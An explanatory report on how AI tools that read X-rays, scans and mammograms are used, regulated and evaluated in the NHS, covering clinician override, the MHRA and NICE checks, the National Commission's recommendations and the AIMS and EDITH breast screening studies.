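# Clinician oversight of AI diagnostic tools in the NHS: validation, bias testing and guidance

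## What do AI diagnostic tools do in the NHS, and what is left to the clinician?

An AI diagnostic tool is software that analyses a medical image and produces a finding, for example that a chest X-ray shows signs of cancer. Developers train it on thousands of past images with known diagnoses. Hospitals and screening services in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) use or are testing such tools on X-rays of the breast, chest and bones, on brain scans and on photographs of skin. A clinician usually makes the decision: a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading scans), a radiographer (who takes the images and may also train to read them), or a doctor or nurse in an emergency department. A decision that goes against the tool's recommendation is called an override.

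A clinician's ability to override an AI tool depends largely on when the tool runs and who sees its output. An emergency doctor who forms a view of a wrist X-ray before checking the software's markings can reject any of them. If software sorts an image as low risk and a radiologist therefore never opens it, the radiologist has no opportunity to override that decision.

### What goes in and what comes out

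A standard breast screening examination produces four mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google tool that analyses all four. One part of the software estimates the likelihood of cancer from the whole set, another draws boxes round suspicious areas, and a third combines the two results to give each box a score. The highest box score becomes the woman's score, and the tool classes her mammograms as abnormal if it exceeds a threshold called the operating point.

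The human reader sees the tool's opinion and the boxes above the threshold, but no scores, so a box just above the threshold looks the same as one far above it. The tool does not analyse the woman's earlier mammograms, which human readers can compare with the new ones. It was also unsuitable for 8.7% of the 50,000 women in the study, for example because they had breast implants. The NHS is now testing mammogram tools in a large trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026.

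Tools for other images give different outputs:

- Chest X-rays: the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, in *AI will never replace doctors*, describes a tool in Bradford that analyses each X-ray within minutes and flags urgent cases, including overnight, when staff might otherwise wait for a formal report.
- Fractures: emergency teams in Grimsby and Scunthorpe joined a two-year pilot in November 2025, according to Hits Radio's *NHS Trust to trial AI for spotting broken bones* (2025). The software returns the X-ray with possible fractures and dislocations marked on it.
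- Stroke scans: Brainomix 360 Stroke, which stroke centres in England use, takes in CT scans of the head. It marks areas of probable damage, scores their extent and flags a suspected blockage in a large artery.
- Skin lesions: DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, takes in a magnified photograph of a mole or other lesion and returns the type of lesion it most resembles, with a recommendation on referral. Some NHS skin cancer services use it.

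AI diagnostic tools are widely used in some specialties and little used in others. Half of England's NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had an AI chest X-ray tool by June 2026, and ministers have allocated £20 million to reach every trust by 2029, according to the government announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. The NHS takes over 7 million chest X-rays a year. Much of this growth stems from a 2023 programme. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme funded 12 networks covering 66 trusts. In Northern Ireland, all five health trusts use one product, BoneView, to spot fractures in emergency departments and minor injury units, according to Digital Health's *Northern Ireland deploys AI tool through Sectra to spot fractures*.

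The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) finds no successful large-scale rollout of AI in NHS medicine outside image analysis. In the college's June 2025 survey, 30% of 571 UK physicians said they never used AI in their clinical work. Of the 317 who answered a question about which tasks AI supported in their organisation, 42% named interpreting radiology and pathology images, the most common answer.

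### How breast screening works without AI

The NHS invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. This amounts to around 2.1 million screens a year, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

1. A first reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, examines the images and records an opinion: either the woman returns to routine screening or the service should recall her, which means inviting her back for further tests.
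2. A second reader examines the same images. This double reading is mandatory under *Breast screening*, the national guidance on image reading. Services can set their software to hide the first opinion from the second reader, though they need not, and the paperwork may give it away in any case.
3. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision. Each service sets its own policy on what else to arbitrate. Some include every case that both readers wanted to recall, as a way of bringing down a high recall rate, or cases in which the woman reported a symptom.
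4. The woman receives her result within two weeks of her appointment. If it is a recall, she attends an assessment clinic, where staff confirm or rule out cancer.

Readers must report at least 5,000 cases a year. Arbitrators should also work in the assessment clinics, where they find out which suspicious shadows turned out to be cancer. Because arbitrators see only cases that someone has already flagged, they cannot find a cancer that both readers missed, but they can spare healthy women a recall. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms* describes a UK analysis of 805,206 women, which found that double reading with arbitration lowered recall and increased cancer detection compared with one reader alone.

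It also takes more than 4 million human readings a year, and Warren and colleagues note that the country has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. That shortage explains much of the interest in AI.

### Where a tool can sit, and what a clinician can override

EDITH tests two positions for AI against ordinary double reading. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), its organisers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, and they assign whole clinic days at random to one of the three pathways. Each centre uses one randomly chosen AI tool. If a woman opts out, two people read her images without AI.

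On one of the AI pathways, the tool replaces the second reader. A person reads the images first, and the software then assesses them. Where the two differ, human arbitrators make the final decision. Only they can overrule the software, and they can also overrule the first reader. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the arbitrators saw the tool's boxes on the images and the first reader's opinion on paper, so they knew which assessment came from the software. If the first reader and the tool both clear a woman, nobody looks at her images again. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes this pathway to women as AI looking for cancers that the expert might have missed. This is accurate, but a reader could think the software is used in addition to the usual two experts, when it replaces one of them.

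In triage, the software assesses each image before any human does. On EDITH's triage pathway, the tool scores mammograms by likelihood of cancer. One person reads those with a low score and two people read those with a high score, and all of them know the tool's result as they read. If a reader disagrees with a low score and recommends recall, the case goes to arbitration. A very high score always leads to arbitration, so only the arbitrators can dismiss it. The Bradford chest tool only changes the order in which doctors read X-rays, so its typical error would be to delay a reading.

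EDITH's organisers promise that at least one human expert will look at every image and that at least two will make the final decisions about cancer detection. The second promise is consistent with recalling a woman after arbitration. It is harder to reconcile with cases where one reader clears a woman and the software gives her a low score, because under the registered pathway only one person has seen her images.

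A tool can also run as a safety check after the usual two human readers have finished. The software goes over the mammograms they cleared, and a clinician rechecks any that it flags. The clinician can dismiss the flag, and the software cannot cancel a recall. This check adds work, while replacing a reader with AI saves it, so the two may be used together. In a study that simulated seventeen ways of placing AI in the breast pathway, the best balance of workload and early detection came from using AI as both second reader and extra safeguard, according to SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

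Fracture software assists clinicians in urgent care by showing its marks with the X-ray. The clinician decides on treatment and may ignore any mark. A radiologist or reporting radiographer still issues the definitive report, sometimes days or weeks later, which gives a second chance to catch errors. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, suggests that clinicians interpret the X-ray before they view the AI result, to reduce the risk of over-reliance. It also expects each hospital to have a protocol for disagreements.

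A tool used as the sole decision-maker acts before any clinician has seen the image. Skin Analytics designed DERM so that it can work this way, in which case patients whose lesions it classes as benign leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist's review. Warren and colleagues raise the possibility that, in future breast screening, a very high-confidence AI result could send a woman to recall without arbitration. A clinician can correct these decisions only afterwards. A wrong recall is discovered at the assessment clinic, but a wrong all-clear may go unnoticed until symptoms appear.

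### Measuring a reader

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 9 have breast cancer. A single reader, human or software, determines who is called back for tests, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Here the reader finds about 7 of the 9 cancers, so the cancer detection rate is about 7 per 1,000 women screened. The other 2 women get a clear result. Their cancers are called interval cancers if symptoms lead to a diagnosis before the next screen is due, or next-round cancers if the next screen finds them.

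Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. At a specificity of 96%, the reader unnecessarily recalls about 40 of 991 healthy women. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 7 of about 47, or about 15%. It is low because cancer is rare in this population, so a small error rate among healthy women produces more recalls than a high detection rate among those with cancer.

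Lowering the operating point makes a tool flag more cases. Suppose that this raises its sensitivity to 90% and cuts its specificity to 92% (the figures are illustrative):

| Per 1,000 women, 9 with cancer | Original operating point | Lower operating point |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 7 | 8 |
| Cancers missed | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy women recalled | 40 | 79 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 9% |

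Finding one more woman's cancer means calling back about 40 more healthy women for tests. When the tool is a second reader, its extra flags go to arbitration first, so much of the extra work falls to the arbitrators. The tool's operating point sets the balance between cancers found and healthy women recalled. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the developer set this point for each centre, using 10,000 of that centre's past cases and rules that the research team had agreed. Warren and colleagues expect the centre's staff to agree it in a live service.

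Real figures are close to those in the example. With two human readers and arbitration, Warren and colleagues measured a recall rate of 4.2%, a detection rate of 7.6 per 1,000 and a positive predictive value of 18%. They put sensitivity at only 48% because they followed the women for 39 months and counted interval and next-round cancers as ones a reader might have caught. Among cancers found at the original screening, sensitivity was 92.6%, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which cancers it includes. In the same data, arbitration raised the specificity of human double reading from 91.3% to 96.5%, which spared about 50 healthy women in every 1,000 a recall. It also lost about one correct flag per 1,000, mostly for cancers that surfaced later.

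Trials often test whether a new method is non-inferior, meaning no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. EDITH's margin for recall is 2 extra women per 1,000, so if standard reading recalled 47 women, as in the example, an AI pathway could recall up to 49 and still be non-inferior. For cancer detection, the trial tests for an increase, and its investigators regard 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful. Because there are so few cancers per 1,000 women, testing either outcome requires a very large trial. A subgroup analysis, which measures performance separately for each group of patients, needs an even larger one, because a group that makes up a tenth of the women would contribute about one cancer for every 1,000 women screened overall.

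### The bodies involved

Several public and professional bodies have a say in whether hospitals may use these tools and in how clinicians work with them.

- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, including diagnostic software.
- NICE assesses treatments and technologies and recommends which of them the NHS should use.
- The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in all four nations on which screening programmes to offer and how to change them.
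- NHS England leads the health service in England, including its screening programmes.
- NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against NHS organisations in England.
- The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of UK doctors, sets their professional standards and investigates complaints against them.
- The Royal College of Radiologists is the professional body for radiologists and cancer doctors, and publishes guidance on their practice.

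## What must an AI tool pass before an NHS hospital can use it?

No single organisation approves AI tools for the whole NHS. A manufacturer must comply with medical device law before selling its software, and the hospital that buys it must then check clinical safety, computer security and the handling of patients' data. NICE may also assess the tool, but hospitals can buy tools it has not assessed. Screening has a further step, because ministers decide how the national programmes work.

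Suppose a company wants to sell an English hospital software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. These are the checks it would meet, some of which can run at the same time:

| Check | Who carries it out | Main evidence | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | The manufacturer alone (Class I) or an approved body (higher classes) | Technical file, including a clinical evaluation | Yes, by law |
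| NICE assessment | A NICE committee | Studies, company data and cost estimates | No |
| DCB0129 | The supplier's clinical safety officer | Safety case for the product | Yes, in England |
| DCB0160 | The hospital's clinical safety officer | Safety case for the product in that hospital | Yes, in England |
| DTAC | The hospital or other buyer | The supplier's answers and documents | NHS England expects it |
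| Data protection impact assessment | The hospital | Account of what happens to patients' data | Yes, by law |

### Medical device law

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, so the fracture tool is one. In Great Britain it comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which sort most devices into Class I (the lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III (the highest). The manufacturer of a Class I device declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an approved body must examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents and issue a certificate. Approved bodies are certification organisations, often commercial, which the MHRA appoints and supervises. The MHRA does not normally test the software itself.

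The technical file for the fracture tool would state its intended purpose, for example to help emergency clinicians find fractures in adults. It would also list the risks and include a clinical evaluation, the manufacturer's case that the tool performs as claimed. For imaging software, that case often relies on a test using stored images for which specialists have already agreed the correct diagnosis. The intended purpose helps determine the tool's class and limits what the certificate covers. If the manufacturer certified the tool as an aid to clinicians, a hospital that let it discharge patients on its own would be using it outside its certificate.

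The British classes come from older EU rules, which the EU replaced in 2021 with stricter ones. Under the new rules, most software that informs a diagnosis is in Class IIa or above. A fracture tool sold across Europe will therefore generally need an outside check, while a similar product sold only in Great Britain might avoid one. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, and Great Britain accepts devices that carry the EU's CE mark.

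### NICE's early-use assessment

A device certificate indicates that a product is acceptably safe and performs as its maker claims, but not that the NHS would benefit from buying it. NICE considers that question. It runs early-use assessments, formerly called early value assessments, for promising products with little evidence. One assessment often covers several competing products.

An outside academic group first reviews the studies and estimates costs and benefits. A committee that includes clinicians and lay members then decides whether the NHS can use the products while collecting more evidence, should use them only in research, or should not use them. If the committee allows early use, NICE publishes a plan listing the questions that the companies and hospitals still have to answer, and it reviews the products again once it has the results. NICE has allowed some fracture tools on these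 terms.

For early use, a product still needs its device certificate and has to meet the NHS procurement criteria. A favourable verdict does not oblige a hospital to buy it.

### Safety cases, procurement and data protection

DCB0129 and DCB0160 are England's clinical safety standards for health IT. The first applies to the supplier and the second to the organisation that installs the product. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a log that lists each hazard, how severe and how likely it is, and what reduces it. A safety case report then presents the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

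One hazard might be that the fracture tool leaves a broken hip unmarked and a tired doctor sends the patient home. The supplier can improve the software and warn users about the fractures it tends to miss, but the hospital has to decide whether its doctors look at the X-ray before they see the software's marks, and who phones the patient when a radiologist's later report contradicts the first reading. The hospital should record those decisions in its own safety case, along with local problems such as an old X-ray machine whose images differ from those the developer used to train the software.

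Neither document normally goes to an outside body for approval. The hospital reviews the supplier's case, and its own safety officer signs off the hospital's case. The quality of these checks therefore depends on how much time and expertise the hospital has.

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which the NHS introduced in 2021, bring the basic requirements together for buyers. The supplier answers questions on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, usability and accessibility, and on whether its product can exchange data with the hospital's other systems. Its evidence includes the DCB0129 documents. A product can meet these criteria without being especially good at finding fractures, because DTAC does not set a standard for diagnostic accuracy.

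UK data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment when it plans to use personal data in a way that carries a high risk. Software that analyses the scans of thousands of patients will normally need one. The hospital records which data the supplier receives, where and for how long the supplier stores them, and who can see them. It must also decide whether the supplier may keep the images to improve its product, since that is a different purpose from treating the patient and needs its own legal basis.

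If the hospital cannot reduce a remaining high risk, it must consult the data protection regulator before it starts. That regulator is now the Information Commission, a new body with a board, which took over the Information Commissioner's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

### The extra step for screening

Ministers decide, on the advice of the UK National Screening Committee, whether to change the rule that two people must read each breast screening mammogram. A screening centre therefore cannot replace one of its readers with AI just because the software is certified and the hospital has completed its paperwork.

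Accuracy in reading mammograms is only part of what the committee considers. Because nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy, the committee has to weigh the benefit of finding more cancers early against unnecessary recalls, treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm, and the cost to the programme. A tool could find more cancers and still leave women worse off overall if many of the extra ones were harmless.

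In 2021 the committee reviewed the research on AI in breast screening and found too little good evidence to support its use in the programme. Many of the studies ran the software on old images, so they could not show how human readers and arbitrators would respond to it in a live service. For now, centres that replace a reader with AI do so as part of research such as the EDITH trial. Even if EDITH succeeds, the committee must review the results and ministers must accept its advice before the national programme changes.

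Outside screening, no equivalent committee exists. A hospital can introduce the fracture tool in its emergency department by its own decision.

### What the checks leave out

Many AI products reach the market without an outside check of their evidence. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, found that manufacturers self-declare many AI-enabled devices as Class I. As a result, the risks and benefits to patients are poorly understood, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a summary on the health technology news site HTN. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals use them. Its finding covers all medical software, so it does not establish how many of the tools that read NHS scans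 are in Class I. Tools also sold in Europe are less likely to be in Class I because EU rules are stricter.

A certificate also reflects only the evidence available at the time of approval. The same software may perform differently after a hospital replaces its scanners or changes how staff use the results, and nobody has to approve the tool again if its performance declines. Manufacturers can update the model to correct the decline, but the process may be slow, as the Commission found that the present rules do not make regular updating easy.

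None of the checks specifically requires a hospital to test a tool on its own patients' images. A careful safety officer may ask for such a test as part of the DCB0160 case, but the manufacturer can obtain its certificate with images from other hospitals or countries. Local data can matter a great deal. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the developer tuned the tool to each centre's past cases. A hospital that uses a tool's standard settings has no comparable assurance about how many patients the tool will flag.

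### What the AI Airlock tested

The MHRA has explored some of these problems with manufacturers in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and the regulator work together on products that existing rules do not fit well. Its pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), manufacturers put forward 40 products, of which five joined the pilot and four completed it. The MHRA and the manufacturers taking part held expert workshops and ran computer tests and hospital trials. In the trials, the software ran alongside doctors on anonymised patient data, but nobody used its outputs to make decisions about patients.

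Each project addressed a different regulatory problem in checking AI products. None measured how accurately an image reader finds disease.

**Artificial test data.** Philips Healthcare used a large language model to produce 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, which could allow a company to test software without using real patients' records. The Medical Devices Regulations do not specify whether or how manufacturers can use synthetic data as evidence of compliance, and no guidance sets quality standards for synthetic text. The team assessed the reports with automated methods and human reviewers. The MHRA was concerned that when one language model judged another's output, the two might share the same errors, and the check would reinforce a mistake instead of finding it. It concluded that independent validation standards are needed.

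**Invented answers.** AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers medical questions with a language model that first retrieves relevant passages from NICE guidelines. In a test of 436 questions, it produced no hallucinations (false statements made up by the model), while a baseline model produced 23. The result is good evidence for retrieval, and the MHRA recommends that guidance encourage it. But the true rate could still be up to about 7 hallucinations per 1,000 questions. The MHRA notes that hallucinations may be rare in testing before sale, so it wants guidance to stress monitoring afterwards.

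The cancer-care company OncoFlow tried several ways of explaining an AI system's output, including plain-language statements, the model's own stated reasons and measures of which inputs most influenced the result. Workshop participants found these promising but wanted clearer direction from the regulator. The Medical Devices Regulations do not cover explainability, and current standards do not specify what kind of explanation a clinician, patient or regulator should receive.

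**Behaviour in use.** Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a system that monitors AI tools in hospitals. The project reviewed 180 reports at two sites and looked for poor-quality data, declining performance and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. At one hospital, the monitoring found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and clinicians' level of experience contributed to it. Two hospitals are too few to show how common this is, but the finding shows that a tool can pass every product check and still pose a risk because of how people use it, a risk the hospital's safety case is supposed to cover.

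The pilot also found that clinicians and manufacturers underuse the existing channels for reporting problems with devices. These are the Yellow Card scheme, mainly for users and patients, and an online system for manufacturers. The MHRA counted anything that could be improved as a regulatory "gap", from loose wording in guidance to loopholes in legislation, so the number of gaps does not measure how unsafe the present system is.

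The scheme has continued since the pilot, and the government has funded it for another three years. Arnold & Porter report that its third phase, which opened for applications in October 2026, focuses on monitoring products after sale and regulating them throughout their life. The MHRA has begun a separate partnership with Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust to test health technologies, including AI devices, in routine NHS settings.

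### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission published its report on 10 September 2026. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an NHS consultant, and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The Commission had no legal powers, and its 44 recommendations do not themselves change any rule.

More than 12,000 people contributed evidence over a year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Commission held roundtables with industry and professional bodies and ran nationally representative polling with Ipsos. The Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. They also wanted regulation to match the level of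 risk and no group to receive worse care. The MHRA (2026) reported in June that a formal call for evidence drew 760 responses from people and institutions.

Many respondents to the call for evidence were dissatisfied with the present rules. HTN reports that 73% disagreed that the framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence too weak. According to *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the technology trade body techUK, two-thirds of industry respondents said the framework restricts innovation. These views are compatible, because a manufacturer can sell a self-declared product with little scrutiny but find it slow and expensive to improve one that has been through a full assessment. People who respond to a call for evidence have a particular interest in the subject, so the percentages may not reflect opinion among clinicians or companies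 in general.

#### Staged authorisation

The Commission's best-known proposal is a staged route to market, which it compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display. A new AI model would start in a limited setting under close supervision, and its manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation after showing that the model was safe and worked well there. HTN reports that the first users would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI.

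Staged authorisation resembles NICE's early-use assessment but would come earlier. NICE allows the NHS to use a product while evidence of its value accumulates, if the product already has its device certificate. Under staged authorisation, real-world evidence would count towards the device authorisation itself.

Patients could benefit sooner from a good tool, and the regulator would see how it performs with real clinicians before allowing wider use. But the first patients would encounter a less proven product, which makes supervision especially important. The Health Foundation's chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at scale. If only the best-prepared hospitals take part in the first stage, their results may also be better than an ordinary hospital could expect.

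For products already on sale, the Commission recommends predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer would describe in advance the changes it expects to make to its software and the limits on those changes. The regulator could then authorise the plan instead of considering every update from the beginning. The US Food and Drug Administration already uses this approach, according to *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, an article on the legal site Mondaq.

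#### Device classification

The Commission wants a clearer definition of which software is a medical device and a new classification system that addresses the weaknesses of self-declared Class I. Some products would face more scrutiny and others less. techUK reports that administrative software, wellbeing apps and some low-risk decision-support tools could fall outside device regulation. If a product has several functions, regulators would concentrate on the medical ones.

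Software that reads scans for signs of cancer or fractures is unlikely to be among the products that stop being regulated, because diagnosis is plainly a medical purpose. A more likely change is that manufacturers of these tools could no longer rely on their own declarations. The number of products affected would depend on where the MHRA draws the boundaries between classes, which it has not yet proposed.

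#### Public safety information

The Commission thinks members of the public should be able to look up the safety of a specific AI device, including any adverse incidents. The service would be modelled on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which let people look up reports of suspected side effects for each medicine. A hospital choosing between two fracture tools could also use it.

The Airlock pilot found that people under-report problems with devices, so incident counts would need careful interpretation. A product with no recorded incidents might be safe, little used or under-reported. A widely used tool in hospitals with good reporting habits could have the most recorded incidents.

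The Commission also recommends telling patients about the use of AI in their care and letting them opt out "where possible or appropriate" (AJ Bell, *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches*). That wording allows for services where opting out is impractical. EDITH already lets women opt out.

#### Enforcement powers

The Commission proposes giving the MHRA stronger powers against manufacturers that break the rules, including the power to fine them. It also proposes faster warnings to healthcare providers and the public about possible safety problems. Fines would give manufacturers a reason to comply, but the MHRA would still have to discover breaches, and it has limited information about products it knows only from the manufacturer's own registration. The proposals on classification and enforcement therefore depend on each other. The Commission also makes recommendations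 on monitoring after installation and patients' access to redress.

### The government's reply

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the government acknowledged the present framework is no longer fully fit for purpose, but made no immediate legal changes. A hospital that buys a fracture tool in December 2026 therefore still works under the existing device rules.

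The first steps have dates:

- By the end of December 2026, the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on predetermined change control plans.
- By spring 2027, it is to consult on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it.
- Also by spring 2027, it is to publish a full plan with responsibilities and deadlines for all the recommendations.

According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the government intends to change the definitions and classes after the consultation through secondary legislation, which ministers can make under powers in an existing Act. The government has also committed to a public search tool for medical device incidents.

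The commitments on the other two main proposals, staged authorisation and additional enforcement powers, are weaker. The MHRA will "explore" them, so acceptance of these recommendations does not guarantee that either will take effect or settle what form it would take.

The Health Bill could bring a larger change by allowing the creation of a licensing regime for medical devices. According to Arnold & Porter, the MHRA might then assess and license devices itself instead of relying on approved bodies. In that case, the public regulator would examine the evidence for the fracture tool, a job that a certification company may do now. Later regulations would set the details, including which devices need a licence.

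## How are AI readers of mammograms tested, and what have the tests found?

Researchers test AI mammogram readers on stored images, in live screening, or both. The outcomes for stored images are already known, so researchers can measure accuracy quickly and fairly precisely, but these tests cannot show whether screening as a whole improves.

AI readers have been tested both on old mammograms and in a randomised trial. In AIMS (AI in Mammography Screening), a study of old NHS mammograms, a Google tool found more cancers than the first human reader but also flagged more healthy women. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings than those without it. The NHS has no randomised results of its own yet, and EDITH, the trial that should provide them, has only just begun.

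### The 2021 evidence review

A University of Warwick team carried out the 2021 evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee and found no prospective accuracy studies, in which researchers use AI to read the mammograms of women attending screening and then follow the women. According to the committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021), AI might reduce workload, missed cancers and unnecessary recalls, or increase any of them.

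The Warwick team also published a version in a medical journal, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), based on a search for studies up to May 2021. Of 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and none was as accurate as two or more radiologists deciding together, according to Links Medicus' *Systematic review finds there is insufficient evidence that AI breast cancer screening* (2021). That finding is out of date, because in AIMS, Google's tool had a higher sensitivity than the final decision of the human readers, and its specificity was within the study's margin.

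The reviewers called for randomised trials and other large studies of commercial tools working with radiologists (The BMJ, 2021). One of them, Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, now leads EDITH with Fiona Gilbert of the University of Cambridge.

### What each kind of study can show

Testing usually starts with a retrospective study, in which researchers run the software on stored mammograms and compare its flags with the diagnoses the women later received. They can include many thousands of women without risk to any patient, and can also compare the software with the opinions human readers recorded at the time. They have to leave out women whose images the developer used for training. The committee also warned against running many versions of one tool on the same test images and keeping the best, because this inflates the accuracy figure.

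In retrospective studies, the software flags some women whom the original readers cleared. These women were not recalled, so they had no biopsy. If cancer appears a year later, researchers count the software's flag as correct. If none appears, they count it as a false alarm, although a biopsy might have found a small cancer. This is called differential verification bias, because some cases are checked by biopsy and others by follow-up, which is less reliable. In the committee's consultation, Richard Sidebottom, a Royal Marsden radiologist who later worked on AIMS, argued that long follow-up deals with much of the problem. The committee replied that long follow-up cannot eliminate the bias, and that prospective studies reduce it because clinics can examine the women whom the AI flags.

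Retrospective studies also leave out how people respond to the software. Researchers can simulate this by combining the tool's result with the first reader's original opinion and assuming how arbitrators would settle disagreements, but the findings then depend on that assumption. The Warwick reviewers thought that one such simulation, which a respondent had sent to the committee, rested on inappropriate assumptions. Warren and colleagues asked real arbitrators to settle the disagreements, though still on old cases.

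The next step is to run the software on new mammograms without showing staff the results, so it cannot affect any woman's care. This tests whether the software works with the service's current machines and computer systems.

In a paired study, human readers and the software assess the same new mammograms, and a flag from either can lead to a recall, so clinics can check the software's extra flags with further tests. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and any examination above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In paired studies in Sweden and Hungary, one human reader with AI found 4–5% more cancers than two human readers. But because every woman in a paired study receives both kinds of reading, there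 is no group without AI for comparison, and researchers cannot tell whether AI screening leads to fewer interval cancers.

Some programmes have introduced AI and compared the results with ordinary reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two such studies, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. These results are encouraging, but AI may not be the cause, because the women screened with it may have differed from the others in age or risk, or the service may have changed its machines or staff in the meantime.

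Randomised trials deal with this by assigning the screening method at random. Large random groups start with nearly the same number of cancers, so a later difference between them comes from either the screening method or luck, and a confidence interval shows how much luck could explain. But each trial tests only one way of using AI. A respondent to the committee's consultation suggested introducing AI gradually, first to sort mammograms and later as a second reader. The committee thought this unlikely to work because each use raises different problems and needs its own studies.

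### AIMS: Google's tool on old NHS mammograms

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on its own, without arbitrators. The team included Google staff as well as NHS and university researchers. They started with 25,000 women from each of five screening services: Cornwall, Leicester and Rutland, Oxford, and two in London. Most of the women had attended in 2015 or 2016. After exclusions, 115,973 remained.

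The researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen even if it was a little late. By then, 2,001 of the women had been diagnosed with breast cancer. The original screen found 876 of the cancers, the next screening round found 789, and the other 336 were interval cancers.

The researchers mainly compared the AI with the first human reader, which they considered the fairest comparison. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

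| | First human reader | Google's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Women flagged for recall | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 7.54 | 9.33 |

The tool found clearly more cancers but was slightly worse at clearing healthy women. Its specificity was 0.9 percentage points lower, which still counted as non-inferior because the researchers had allowed a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous for a screening test, since a 5-point drop would mean about 50 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. The 0.9-point drop means about 9. In practice, arbitrators would review those flags before the service recalled anyone.

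The rise in the cancer detection rate, from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000, is partly hypothetical. The higher rate includes every flagged woman who was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, whether or not anyone could have found the cancer at the time. The tool flagged about 800 of the 876 cancers found at the original screen. It also flagged 25% of the interval cancers and 25% of the next-round cancers, about 280 women in all, or 2.4 per 1,000. Nobody recalled these women on the tool's advice, so the higher rate is correct only if an assessment clinic would have found their cancers, in some cases three years early.

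That is plausible for many of them. When the tool flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases and the exact site in 58%. In the remaining cases, the clinic might have examined the wrong area and sent the woman home. Some correct flags are also due to chance. The tool flags nearly 6% of women who stay free of cancer, so it would flag about the same share of women who later develop cancer even if their mammograms showed no sign of it.

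Kelly and colleagues then simulated the tool as second reader:

- Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, to about 134,000.
- Arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.
- Total reading time fell by 32%, on the assumption that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.
- Detection before arbitration rose by 18–20%, to 10.2 per 1,000, depending on which cases a service sends to arbitration.

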